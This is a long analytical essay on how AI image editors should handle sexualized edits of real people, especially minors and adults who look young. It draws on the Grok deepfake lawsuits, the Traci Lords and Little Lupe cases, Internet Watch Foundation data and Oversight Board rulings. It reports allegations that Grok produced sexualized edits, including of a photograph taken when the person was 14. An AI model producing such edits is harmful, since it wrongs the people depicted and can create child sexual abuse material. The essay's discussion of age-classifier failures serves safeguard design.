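Ofcom said in October 2026 that it had gathered its evidence on X and would decide whether the company had complied with its duties on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional view. Its investigation does not cover images created in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the UK's Online Safety Act treats chatbots.

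The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X submitted under EU law and found that none assessed Grok. On child protection, the reports dealt mostly with age assurance and minors' access to the platform, which concern the age of users. One report classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

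American courts have so far ruled mainly on where and when cases may proceed. In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Another federal judge declined to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools while xAI challenges it as a violation of free speech (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). The Minnesota law, like the Canadian finding, protects identifiable people of any age. xAI has also sued a man it accuses of using Grok to generate sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

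### Adults in photographs from their childhood

Ashley St. Clair alleges in her lawsuit that Grok produced sexual deepfakes of her as an adult and as a child, according to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. Grok allegedly altered a photograph of her at 14 to show her in a bikini, according to the Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. CNN's report, carried by the television station KEYT, adds that she had publicly told Grok she did not consent. The news reports agree, but they all rely on her complaint.

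No court has yet decided whether those allegations are true. After St. Clair sued in New York in January 2026, xAI moved the case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring her claims there. The New York judge denied her request for an immediate order against the company but told xAI to explain why the court should not grant one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal*, 2026). In July a judge refused to delay the transfer of her case to Texas while she asked an appeals court to intervene (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). In October a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit against her, which concerns where she may sue rather than what Grok produced (Clough, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*, 2026).

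If the allegation is true, an appearance check on the source image might well have blocked the edit, since most 14-year-olds look like minors. Software that identified St. Clair and looked up her date of birth would have allowed the edit unless it also had the photograph's approximate date.

The case would be harder if she were 17 in the photograph but looked 22. She would pass both the appearance check and the lookup. A date on the original post might be the only sign that the picture shows a minor.

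### The Traci Lords films

The American pornography industry faced a similar problem in the 1980s. Traci Lords appeared in dozens of films before she turned 18, using false identity documents that gave her age as 22. When the authorities discovered her actual age in 1986, distributors withdrew the films, even though she looked like an adult in them.

Rubin Gottesman, who ran X-Citement Video, sold an undercover police officer 49 tapes that Traci Lords had made while under 18, and later shipped him eight more in Hawaii. News reports had already revealed her age. Federal law punished anyone who "knowingly" transported or distributed such material, but on its most natural reading, the law required a seller to know only that he was distributing something, not that it was sexually explicit or that the performer was a minor. An appeals court struck the law down because it did not require the seller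 to know the performer's age.

In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. It upheld the law by reading "knowingly" to cover both the sexual content and the performer's age. The majority reasoned that sexually explicit films of adults can be lawful, so the performer's age separates innocent conduct from a crime. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the performer was a minor and that the seller knew it. The performer's apparent age may help show what the seller knew, but it does not change whether the performer was a minor.

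The Court treated producers differently because they deal with performers in person and can find out their ages more easily than distributors, who have only the picture. In a 1988 case about another Lords film, an appeals court had allowed producers a narrow defence if they could show by clear and convincing evidence that they did not know Lords's age and could not reasonably have learned it. Congress also passed a law that year requiring producers to check performers' identification and record their dates of birth.

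The operator of an AI editor makes a new image, as a film producer does, but like a distributor it never meets the person shown and usually has no documents to inspect. The comparison is limited because Lords did perform in the films, while an edited photograph shows something that never happened. Under US law, the question is then whether the edited photograph depicts an identifiable minor.

Rule-writers can use the decision's distinction between what is forbidden and who is to blame for it. A rule can forbid every sexualized edit of a person who was under 18 in the source image, and reserve penalties for people who knew or should have known the person's age. A boy who uploads a classmate's photograph usually knows her age from the start, but the operator may learn it only from a complaint. The operator is then in the same position as Gottesman after the news reports.

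## Childlike edits of real adults

Viewers took Traci Lords for an adult when she was a minor. Conversely, an adult can look like a child, either because an edit has changed her appearance or because she has always looked young. An apparent-age classifier can label edits "child" even when they deserve very different treatment from one another.

A film studio may make a 40-year-old actor look ten for a flashback, or a family may make a grandfather look like a schoolboy on his birthday card. These childlike edits are harmless. A sexualized childlike edit makes a recognizable adult look like a child in a sexual picture. The classifier may also label a 25-year-old who looks 16 as a child when she asks the editor to remove a stranger from her holiday photograph, although that edit doesn't change her apparent age.

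| | Harmless childlike edit | Sexualized childlike edit | Ordinary edit of an adult who looks young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual age | Adult | Adult | Adult |
| Apparent age in the source image | Adult | Adult | Minor |
| Apparent age in the output | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Sexual content added | No | Yes | No |
| Right decision | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

The rows for actual age and for the output are the same in every column, so neither test can be used to distinguish these edits. The sexualized edit differs from the birthday card in its sexual content. A ban on every output that looks like a child would block both, while a ban on only sexualized edits would allow the card.

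Comparing the source image with the output can reveal that an edit made someone look more childlike, but it cannot show that the woman on holiday is an adult. This limitation matters if the requested edit is sexualized, or if the editor refuses all uploads that appear to show children, as OpenAI's did at launch in March 2025. It hardly matters for removing a stranger from the photo, which would be harmless even if the woman were 16.

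### How each test fails on a sexualized childlike edit

Suppose a user uploads a concert photograph of a 30-year-old singer and asks for a sexualized picture in which she looks like a child. A rule that considers only her actual age would allow this because she is 30. Confirming her date of birth would only make the operator more certain that the rule permits the edit.

Checking the apparent age of the person in the output may stop the picture, but the operator will then record a suspected child and nothing about the singer. If the picture gets out and she complains, she would show that she is the person in it and that she is 30. A moderator who applies only the age rule might then conclude that no child appears in the picture and restore it.

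*The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making* explains that the law of England and Wales treats CSAM as wrongful in itself, whereas offences involving intimate images of adults generally depend on a lack of consent or a denial of dignity. The article argues that officials who notice one wrong can overlook the other. In *R v Hargrave* (2025), a police officer filmed his stepdaughter, aged 14 to 15, with a hidden camera. The prosecution and the judge treated voyeurism, which carries at most two years in prison, as the main offence, although producing indecent photographs of a child carries up to ten. The officer received a 13-month suspended sentence.

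Officials in that case gave too little weight to the fact that the victim was a child, while in the singer's case they may overlook the adult. An operator can guard against both mistakes by allowing both labels on one picture, so that removing the child label leaves the other in place.

The appearance test can also miss the edit. The body, clothing or setting may make the singer seem childlike while her face still looks 30. Software that estimates age from the face would then put her at about 30, and more accurate software would do the same. Ignoring the body helps such software when an edit gives a teenager an adult figure, but here it makes the software miss the edit.

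The same article describes a photograph of an adult, altered to give them a childlike body, as a typical "pseudo-photograph", the UK legal term for an image that appears to be a photograph. Edits can also combine a child's face with an adult's body. An analyst quoted in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) recalls early deepfake videos that put a known child victim's face on an adult performer. A check that reports a single age for the whole picture can hide either mismatch between face and body.

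A reviewer who looks at the whole picture is more likely to notice when an edit makes an adult look like a child, but may also object to an adult in a school-uniform costume who still plainly looks like an adult. It is more useful to ask whether the picture as a whole gives the impression of a child, which is roughly how UK law approaches altered photographs.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

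The Internet Watch Foundation reported in October 2023 that offenders were using AI to make celebrities look like children. The foreword to its *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) describes the organization as already seeing this "de-aging". Its 25 October statement, *‘Worst nightmares’ come true as predators are able to make thousands of …* (2023), adds that offenders depicted the celebrities in scenes of child sexual abuse. Most of the targets were female singers and film stars, according to *Paedophiles are using AI to ‘de-age’ female film stars into kids* (2023), the Foundation's summary of a Metro article. The Foundation did not release the celebrities' names.

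Its 2023 study covers one dark web forum in September of that year, when users posted 20,254 AI-generated images there. Twelve analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law, including 2,562 that looked like photographs. They spent a combined 87.5 hours on the work, an average of about 28 seconds per image.

These figures don't include a separate count of adults whom offenders had made to look like children. The analysts sorted the realistic criminal images by the age of the child shown, so a singer made to look nine would probably count as a child aged seven to ten. They could also discard an image because it showed a known or suspected adult, but they recorded no images in either category. That may be because no de-aged celebrities appeared on this forum that month, or because the analysts went by apparent age. The study also excludes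 sexual images of non-consenting adults, so it could include the singer's picture as an image of a child without examining the wrong done to her.

Doubtful ages were uncommon on the forum. Of the 8,130 images that analysts discarded, they marked 390 (about 5%) as "Age in Question", and only 37 of the realistic criminal images showed someone who appeared to be 14 or older. The Internet Watch Foundation explains that users of a forum dedicated to child abuse have less reason to make borderline images than people who make adult pornography. A general-purpose image editor would probably receive a larger share of borderline cases.

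Later totals are higher but also do not show how many of the pictures began as photographs of adults. *Harm without limits* counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that the Foundation assessed in 2025 as showing realistic child sexual abuse. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide for people who work with children, gives the Foundation's total for the year as 8,111, from 498 reports. *Generative AI*, a report from UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice, lists adults whose images offenders have de-aged among the victims. These sources support the claim that the practice exists, but they do not establish its scale.

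A realistic picture of this kind can also start a search for a child who does not exist. The Internet Watch Foundation fears that analysts will miss chances to protect real children if they spend their time on thousands of artificial ones. But it thinks it is unlikely to refer such a child to the police, because its analysts make a referral only when they have identifying information, such as a name, school or region, which they would expect a purely AI-generated image to lack.

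That safeguard may be weaker for edited photographs. An edit can leave a street sign or school building from the source image in the background, which could send investigators to a real place to look for a child who doesn't exist. Someone may recognize a famous adult and end the search, but investigators can't count on that for a private person. The editor's operator is better placed than the police because it has the source image. If it reports the output, it can say that the person in the original looked like an adult, without claiming to know her age.

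### The Little Lupe case

Investigators can also mistake an adult for a child in unedited footage. A man named Carlos bought pornographic DVDs in Venezuela and was carrying them home to New York when a customs officer in Puerto Rico searched his bag. One film featured a performer known as Little Lupe, and its title included a warning not to be fooled by her baby face. The customs officer, two federal agents and two pediatricians all concluded that she was a minor. Prosecutors charged Carlos with possessing and transporting child pornography, and he faced five to 20 years in prison.

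The defendant's lawyers found the performer, Little Lupe, through the website named on the film. She was 23, and had been 19 when she made it. At the trial, a pediatrician testifying for the government was "100 percent sure" that she was underage. Little Lupe then took the stand as the first defence witness, identified herself in the videos and produced documents that proved her age. She was 4 feet 10 inches tall and weighed 79 pounds. After a recess, the government asked the court to dismiss the charges.

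This account comes from Héctor Ramos-Vega, one of the defence lawyers, in The Federal Lawyer (2010), a magazine for lawyers who practise in the US federal courts. It gives only the defence's view of the evidence and leaves out how the pediatricians reached their conclusion.

Five people agreed about the performer's age, and all were wrong because they were looking at the same misleading appearance. An operator should therefore be wary of treating agreement among reviewers as confirmation. The pediatrician's certainty was no more reliable. However, a single case cannot show how often experts make such mistakes, and this one came to a lawyer's attention because the performer looked exceptionally young.

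Documents can mislead people about age, just as appearance can, and Traci Lords's false papers helped to do so. Little Lupe's papers were genuine and corrected a mistake about her age. An editor that accepts proof of age therefore has to consider whether it is genuine and whether it belongs to the person in the photograph. Little Lupe showed that her papers were hers by appearing in court.

Her documents ended the case because the only question was whether a child had taken part in the film. In the singer's case, proof that she is 30 should stop investigators from searching for a child, but it should not lead the operator to restore a sexualized picture that makes her look like one. A rule has to state which decisions proof of adulthood can reverse. Otherwise, evidence that clears a false alarm could also be used to justify releasing a picture that wrongs the adult it shows.

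### Adults who look young

Little Lupe's build was unusual, but many adults look younger than they are, some for medical reasons. Without treatment, people with Kallmann syndrome do not start or do not finish puberty. Growth hormone deficiency in childhood can leave an adult very short. Software that examines only the face may correctly classify a short woman with a mature face as an adult, while a reviewer who sees the whole picture may take her for a child. Both may misclassify an adult who has not gone through puberty as a child.

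In the earlier calculation with a mean error of 1.45 years, false alarms fall unevenly. Suppose two women are exactly 25, but one looks her age and the other looks 17. With a cut-off of 18, the software would classify the woman who looks 17 as a minor about 71% of the time, and the other almost never. With a cut-off of 21, the figures would be about 99% and 1.4%. The same people would therefore receive most of the refusals, which an average false-alarm rate would not show.

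Another photograph would probably not help her much, since she would look young in most pictures. She might also have to explain her body or medical history to a stranger to use a service that other adults use without being questioned.

How much an age rule limits a young-looking woman depends on what it forbids. If it covers only sexualized edits, she can still change the background of a wedding photograph or repair an old print, but she may be unable to edit swimwear pictures for her online shop or a picture of herself in a dance costume. If the editor refuses every photograph of someone who looks like a child, she can't make any of these edits. An operator that wants a large age buffer can therefore reduce the harm to young-looking adults by applying it only to sexualized edits.

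An operator can refuse an edit because the person in the photograph might be a minor, but it needs stronger evidence before it accuses the user of a crime. A woman who cannot edit a swimwear picture loses some time and perhaps some income, and may reasonably feel insulted. The consequences are far more serious if the operator closes her account or reports her to the police. Carlos could have faced prison, deportation and registration as a sex offender.

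### Whether childlike images of adults harm children

A sexualized childlike edit made without the adult's consent wrongs that adult, which is reason enough to refuse it. Whether it also harms children matters most when the adult has consented to the edit or asked for it.

The Internet Watch Foundation argues that realistic synthetic material reinforces sexual interest in children and makes violence against them seem normal, and that some viewers may go on to seek contact with a child. These arguments concern the effect on viewers, who may see a child even if the person in the source image was 30. Offenders can also use such pictures to groom or coerce children, who cannot know how old the original person was.

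Its main evidence about contact comes from surveys by Protect Children, a Finnish organization. In a 2021 survey of 5,171 people who used CSAM, 44% said viewing it had made them think about seeking direct contact with children, and 37% said they had sought such contact. In a 2022 study of 1,546 people, 58% said they at least occasionally feared that viewing CSAM could lead them to commit sexual acts against a child.

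These figures are alarming, but they don't establish that the images caused the behaviour. People with a strong sexual interest in children may be more likely both to look for the images and to seek contact. Those who answer an anonymous survey may also differ from those who ignore it. The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI-generated images, or of pictures made from photographs of adults. The Internet Watch Foundation writes that the findings show a "clear link" between viewing the material and a lower inhibition against further offending. The surveys do support a link between viewing and contact, but they don't show that childlike edits cause contact.

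The usual reply is that no child was used. Society punishes making or keeping CSAM severely largely because making it usually involves abusing a child and each copy prolongs the harm. On this view, a picture made from a photograph of a consenting adult has no victim and might even draw some viewers away from recordings of real abuse. The National Crime Agency lists the belief that AI-generated material is "victimless" among offenders' reasons for making it, but the belief isn't false just because offenders hold it.

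The reply claims that there is no victim and that no child was used. The first claim is wrong whenever the adult has not consented, as in the celebrity cases. The second may be true of the photograph but not of the software. The Foundation reports that offenders routinely train models on existing images of abuse, and a picture from such a model depends on abused children. This objection would not apply to an editor whose developer had kept such images out of its training data.

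No one has shown that synthetic images could replace recordings of real abuse, and the Foundation states that there is no evidence that they reduce harm. That does not establish that the images increase abuse, and the surveys cannot show whether they do. A better study would compare similar people with and without access to synthetic material, but it is hard to see how researchers could do this ethically.

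A rule-writer doesn't have to wait for that study. Even if the adult has consented, the picture can circulate without any record of her consent or age. Moderators and police may then spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, and someone who shows the picture to a real child can use it as they would any other such picture. These risks do not depend on a disputed theory about viewers' desires. A refusal denies the consenting adult one kind of picture but leaves harmless childlike edits available. The case for refusal is strong, although it falls well short of showing that making such a picture is as serious as abusing a child.

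If the harm depends only on what a viewer sees, as the argument about viewers implies, it could apply to a sexual picture of any adult who looks very young. A rule based on that argument would restrict women like Little Lupe because of their bodies. The singer's picture is different because someone deliberately made her look like a child. A rule against sexualized edits that make an adult look like a child could reflect that difference and still treat a young-looking adult like other adults, once the operator has good evidence that she is one. Without that evidence, the operator cannot distinguish her from a 16-year-old and has to refuse a sexualized edit of either.

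## Harm to the person in the photograph and what age adds to it

When a stranger or a classmate makes a sexualized edit of someone's photograph, much of the harm is the same whether she is 16 or a young-looking adult. The edit puts a recognizable person into a sexual picture she did not choose, and people who know her may see it, believe it and pass it on. It does this harm even though nobody performed a sexual act for a camera.

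### What victims report

Researchers use the term *image-based sexual abuse* for taking, making or sharing intimate images without consent, or threatening to share them. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) asked adults in several countries about it in mid-2023. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) reports that 22.6% of the roughly 16,000 respondents had experienced it, and lists anxiety, stress and depression among the effects. The figure covers both real and altered photographs, so it doesn't show how common sexualized edits are.

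Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 6% said that someone had made a "deepfake nude" of them, meaning a fake sexual image of a real person. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026) asked 657 Americans aged 13 to 17 a similar question, and 4% said yes. Another 13% were not sure whether they had ever seen such an image of someone else their age. The drop from 6% to 4% could easily be due to chance or a difference between the samples. The later survey closed on 1 December 2025, a month before the surge of Grok edits on X.

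Boys reported being targeted at least as often as girls. In the later survey, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said they had been targeted. In the earlier one, the rate was highest among younger teenage boys and young adult women, at 10%. These percentages come from small numbers of victims, but they are a reason to test an editor on photographs of boys as well as girls.

Both surveys could count only victims who knew about the image. In the earlier one, 24 respondents admitted making a deepfake nude of someone else, and 27% of them said they had never shared it. That is only six or seven people, so the percentage is unreliable, but their answers show that some victims have no way of finding out.

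*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that victims describe humiliation, violation, anxiety and loss of control over their image even when the picture is entirely synthetic, but that it is not yet clear whether such images cause a distinct pattern of trauma. Offenders also make new pictures of children whose past abuse was recorded, so new material can keep appearing long after a child is safe.

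The damage depends partly on who sees the picture. *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), a decision by the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's content rulings, mentions an 18-year-old woman in Pakistan. Her father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man went viral, though a moderator elsewhere might have seen nothing sexual in it.

In Thorn's survey of 13- to 20-year-olds, 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown, most often mentioning emotional effects and damage to reputation. The rest thought that the images were harmless or that it depended on the situation, many of them because the picture is fake. One 16-year-old girl said that the panic ends once everyone knows the picture is fake. Victims' accounts of being humiliated by synthetic pictures count against her view, and most of the people giving these opinions had never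 been targeted, though she may be right about some victims.

In the same survey, 62% of people who had not been targeted expected that they would tell a parent or another trusted adult, but only 34% of the 82 victims had done so. Almost half of the victims had blocked the person responsible, and 35% had reported that person to the platform. A rule that protects victims only after they complain would therefore leave many without help, even if the operator handled every complaint perfectly.

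### An image that nobody else sees

If the harm lies in other people seeing the picture, a picture kept on one person's computer may not wrong anyone. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, tests several theories on a case devised by Carl Öhman. A posts ordinary pictures of herself, and B uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that no one but B, not even A, can ever see the deepfake or learn of it. Öhman thinks most people would still say B had done something wrong.

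An account based on harm has trouble explaining why, because A suffers no distress, loses no job and faces no blackmail. Kirkpatrick changes the case to rule out the answer that B harms A simply by seeing her as a sexual object. In the new version, a program picks A at random, and B never looks at the picture or learns whom it shows. It is then hard to say how A is worse off.

Öhman argues that deepfake pornography is wrong because it belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this makes many real cases worse, but asks us to imagine that A is a rich, white, heterosexual man. Most people would probably say that B had wronged him too. If so, sexism can explain how serious the wrong is in most cases, but not why the act is wrong in every case.

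Kirkpatrick proposes that people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their likeness. A trespasser who crosses a field and damages nothing still wrongs the owner, because it was up to the owner to decide who could cross. B likewise makes a decision about A's likeness that was up to A. On this view, sexual fantasy is different because it stays in B's mind and doesn't use A's image as raw material.

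Much of the argument depends on that distinction, but some people will reject it because they regard a deepfake that nobody else can see as a fantasy with technical help. Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate here, and offers the theory to explain what was wrong with B's act to readers who already believe it was wrong. A sceptic will find little reason in it to agree with them.

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. A sexual act and a picture of it need separate consent. If a couple have consensual sex in a rented holiday flat, the owner still wrongs them by filming it with a hidden camera. Making a sexual image therefore requires the consent of the person in it. Benn argues that this is partly because the person is identifiable, and an edited picture can identify someone just as well as an unedited one.

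Benn considers two rival explanations of the harm, defamation and invasion of privacy, and finds both incomplete. Defamation involves making someone look immoral or ridiculous, and a picture of a child being abused does neither to the child. Invasion of privacy fits hidden-camera images well, but an edited image may expose nothing private, since the body in it may be invented.

The last point also weakens Benn's comparison, because the owner of the flat, unlike B, intruded on something that really happened. A sceptic could accept that secret filming requires consent but deny that private editing does. Benn's argument still has an advantage for a rule-writer, because it doesn't depend on showing that sexual images cause later violence, which researchers have found very hard to establish.

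The operator of an image editor doesn't have to settle this dispute. Öhman's case depends on a guarantee that the picture can never spread, and no operator can give one once the user has the file. Of Thorn's 24 creators, 65% had shared what they made. The operator can't know in advance which users will keep the picture private, so the ordinary harms of exposure are enough to justify refusing the edit.

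### From how an image looks to lack of consent

A 2024 Oversight Board decision shows how a rule that describes the picture, rather than what someone did to the person in it, can cover one explicit AI image and miss another. The case concerned two such images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. Meta's nudity rule covered the American image because it showed a kind of sexual touching that the rule listed. It did not cover the Indian image, which showed the woman nude from behind, because the rule prohibited only close-ups of that kind of nudity.

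A separate Meta rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" covered both images. The company explained that "derogatory" meant sexualized in a way the target would probably not want. The Board replied that "non-consensual" would be clearer, and recommended moving the rule to Meta's policy on sexual exploitation. An Indian charity that helps victims remove such images told the Board that it had never heard of the rule.

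Meta (2024) declined to change the word. The existing rule let its moderators remove a sexualized edit without any sign that the person objected, and Meta argued that requiring such a sign would make the rule cover fewer images. A rule based on consent does carry this risk, because a picture usually doesn't show that the person didn't consent. The Board answered that Meta could treat the manipulation itself as a sign that the person had not agreed.

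The dispute continued in the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a 2026 decision about a private individual. Two users reported an Instagram video to Meta as pornography. One of them appealed to the Board, saying the video was an AI impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. When the Board raised the case, Meta left the video up but restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was a real person, since she had not reported the video herself. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and described AI impersonation as "non-consensual by default". It also found that Meta had not meaningfully carried out the 2024 recommendations, although it had extended its policy on intimate images to AI-generated ones in October 2025.

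Restricting the video to adults was a check on the viewer's age, which did nothing for the woman it showed.

In 2024 the Board decided not to recommend that Meta presume a lack of consent for all intimate images. It concluded that this would remove too many legitimate pictures and that Meta's automated tools could not handle it. Meta receives a finished picture and has to work out whether anyone altered it and whether it shows a real person. An image editor has an easier task because it receives the source image and the request, which together show that the sexual content is new. It can reasonably treat the person as not having agreed unless there is good evidence that she has.

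### Whether age still decides anything

The main objection to any age test for sexualized edits is that it complicates the rule without adding protection if the editor already refuses every such edit of a real person who has not consented. That editor would refuse to sexualize a girl or woman photographed at a bus stop whether she was 17 or 22. It wouldn't need her date of birth, and it would avoid the errors of age estimation.

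Whether that is right depends on what the rule does when the person agrees.

| Rule for sexualized edits of real people | Adult who agrees | Adult who has not agreed | Minor who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all of them | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Allow them with consent, with no age test | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Allow them with an adult's consent only | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |

The table assumes that the operator can establish consent and age correctly. Under the middle rule, a 17-year-old could upload her own photograph and ask for a sexualized version, or her boyfriend could do so with her agreement. Better proof of consent would not help, because her consent would be genuine. Such requests are likely, since 23% in Thorn's survey of 13- to 20-year-olds thought it was legal for a minor to make a deepfake nude of themselves.

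Benn holds that children cannot consent to sexual images, so making one always wrongs the child. As a claim about the ability to consent, this argument is strongest for young children and harder to defend near 18, because many countries let 16-year-olds consent to sex but set 18 as the limit for sexual images. Benn's point that an act and a picture of it need separate permission explains how the two limits can differ, but it doesn't show that 18 is the right age for pictures. A fixed limit still has a good practical justification, because an operator cannot assess each teenager's maturity and a picture can still exist after the person who agreed to it has changed their mind.

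The reply based on consent therefore holds wherever a rule lets adults agree to sexualized edits of themselves, but it doesn't apply to an operator that refuses all such edits. That operator still needs to know about age for other reasons.

Cases involving children bring duties to report and heavier penalties. Age also affects how quickly anyone looks at a complaint. Meta told the Oversight Board in 2024 that it could automatically close a report that nobody had reviewed within 48 hours, unless its software rated a violation very likely. Reports of CSAM were exempt. Two complaints about similar pictures could therefore be treated differently because one user reported child abuse and the other reported pornography.

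This reply holds for what happens after the refusal, but it does not justify making the refusal depend on an age test. The operator could sensibly refuse first and look for evidence of age afterwards, so that uncertainty about age would never delay the refusal.

For milder edits, the person's age affects whether to refuse. Every rule must draw a line between a sexualized edit and an ordinary change of clothes, and many operators will allow edits to pictures of adults that they should not allow for children. In *The Conflation of Images and the Problem of Making*, Gillespie describes a similar difference in English law. One covert photograph taken up a schoolgirl's skirt may not have shown enough for the modern upskirting offence, which protects people of any age, but it could still be an indecent photograph of a child, because the law on those has a lower threshold.

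An operator might allow an edit that puts an adult in a low-cut evening dress and poses her for a nightclub poster, treating it as ordinary fashion editing, but refuse the same edit for a girl of 14. A rule on sexualized edits with a single threshold would have to permit both or refuse both. An age test is therefore useful even if the operator bars all nudity, although it brings back the problem of adults who look young.

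I find this reply convincing, with two limits. It holds only to the extent that the operator allows the milder edits for adults, and the death in Pakistan shows that an edit can endanger an adult without being sexual by Western standards. The lower threshold should also take context into account. A parent who removes a stranger from a picture of a child at a swimming pool has not sexualized anyone, but a rule against editing any picture with a swimsuit in it would block that edit too.

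Evidence of age can also make up for missing evidence about consent. Suppose an operator accepts a user's statement that the person in the picture is his girlfriend and has agreed to the edit. A moderator can rarely disprove this from the files, but the photograph may have a caption giving her school year, which is enough to refuse the edit whether or not she agreed. An operator that trusts its users about consent therefore needs an age test more than one that demands proof.

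### What the Hargrave case lost

In *R v Hargrave*, a police officer covertly filmed his stepdaughter. The case involved no AI, and nobody doubted that she was 14 to 15. It therefore shows that a child's age can be left out of a decision even when everyone knows it.

Investigators found more than 200 still and moving images, 87 of which counted as indecent photographs of a child. The officer pleaded guilty to two counts of making such photographs and two of voyeurism. Prosecutors charged the filming as voyeurism rather than as *taking* indecent photographs. They treated "making" as storing the files, so they regarded the filming as the main crime.

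Gillespie traces this reading to *R v Bowden*, an earlier case where the Court of Appeal held that downloading an image counts as "making" a photograph. Under later sentencing guidelines, a simple download is treated as possession, so "making" can sound like the lesser act of keeping a copy. But the officer had created these images, and the guidelines class creating an original image as production.

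The starting point for the sentence depended on the choice of lead offence. Producing images of this kind has a starting point of 18 months in prison and a range of one to three years, while the starting point for the voyeurism was 26 weeks. The Solicitor General challenged the 13-month suspended sentence as too lenient, but the Court of Appeal thought that treating the images as production would have made no difference.

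Gillespie replies that the court compared a final sentence for voyeurism with a starting point for production. Several facts should have raised the sentence for production, including the breach of trust and the officer's efforts to stop his wife and son from reporting him. Gillespie expects a correct analysis would have produced a longer sentence, but accepts that a judge might still have suspended it. It is therefore unclear whether the wrong label kept the officer out of prison. It is clearer that the label put an offence that can have an adult victim at the centre of a case about the sexual exploitation of a child.

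A moderator could make the same mistake with an edited photograph. If the complaint form offers "intimate image shared without consent", and that describes the picture accurately, the moderator may choose it without considering other categories. The operator would remove the picture, but might never report it as CSAM or apply the stricter penalty to the account. Collecting more evidence of age would not prevent this, just as it would not have helped in *Hargrave*.

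Gillespie points out that if the intimate-image offences covered only adult victims, prosecutors who did not know the victim's age would have to charge intimate-image and child-image offences as alternatives. He adds that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, warned that such a restriction could have unintended consequences. He prefers guidance that tells prosecutors to start from the child law whenever they know that the image shows a child, unless they have strong reasons not to. An operator can follow the same order. When it knows that the person was a minor, it responds under its child category and keeps the intimate-image label on the record. When it doesn't know, it can remove the picture at once for lack of consent and keep the question of age open.

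## Whether the law looks at the person or at the picture

An operator that puts an edited photograph in its child category relies on a definition of "child", and laws define the word differently. Some laws go by the actual age of a real person, others by how old the person in the picture looks, and several use both tests. The differences show in the cases of the girl at the bus stop, who is 17 and looks 22, and the 30-year-old singer whom a user makes look like a child.

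### Two tests in one American statute

US federal law still uses the term "child pornography". Section 2256 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions for chapter*, defines it in three alternative ways, lettered (A), (B) and (C).

Paragraph (8)(A) covers pictures whose production involved "the use of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". The person must actually have been a minor and must really have engaged in that conduct. The Traci Lords films meet both requirements. A sexualized edit of the photograph of the girl at the bus stop does not, because she was only standing there in a winter coat.

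Paragraph (8)(B) covers a digital or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from" one of a minor engaged in such conduct. An image is indistinguishable if an ordinary person viewing it would conclude that it shows an actual minor. For edited photographs, the test therefore depends on appearance, as judged by a hypothetical ordinary viewer rather than a pediatrician or a classifier. Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings do not count as indistinguishable.

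Paragraph (8)(C) covers a picture made or altered so that an "identifiable minor" seems to be taking part in such conduct. Under paragraph (9), an identifiable minor is someone who can be recognized as an actual person by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark. The person must also have been a minor when the picture was made or altered, or an image of them as a minor must have been used to make or alter it.

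The words about using "an image as a minor" cover every edit of a photograph taken before the person turned 18. They therefore cover Ashley St. Clair, who is now an adult but was 14 in the photograph that Grok allegedly altered. The alternative condition, that the person is a minor when the picture is made, matters mainly when there is no source image, such as when a user names a famous 16-year-old whose face the model has learned.

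Prosecutors do not have to prove who the minor is. Under § 2252A of the U.S. Code, which lists the offences, a judge normally excludes a depicted minor's name and address from the trial if the government asks, but allows evidence of her "age or approximate age". Paragraph (8)(C) therefore shows that a test can depend on a real person's age and still leave her anonymous.

The table applies both paragraphs to a sexually explicit edit of a recognizable person. As before, a person counts as a minor if she was under 18 in the source image.

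| Person and output | Paragraph (8)(B) | Paragraph (8)(C) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor who looks like a minor | Covered | Covered |
| Minor who looks like an adult | Not covered | Covered |
| Adult who looks like a minor | Covered, subject to a defence | Not covered |
| Adult who looks like an adult | Not covered | Not covered |

Both paragraphs apply only to "sexually explicit conduct", a much narrower category than sexualized edits. It includes sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals, anus or pubic area. Congress declared in 1994 that such an exhibition need not involve nudity, so a picture of a clothed person can still be covered. But many of the bikini edits that Grok produced would probably not meet the definition. An operator that banned only what the statute covers would therefore allow edits of 14-year-olds that few people would defend.

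### What a defendant can prove about age

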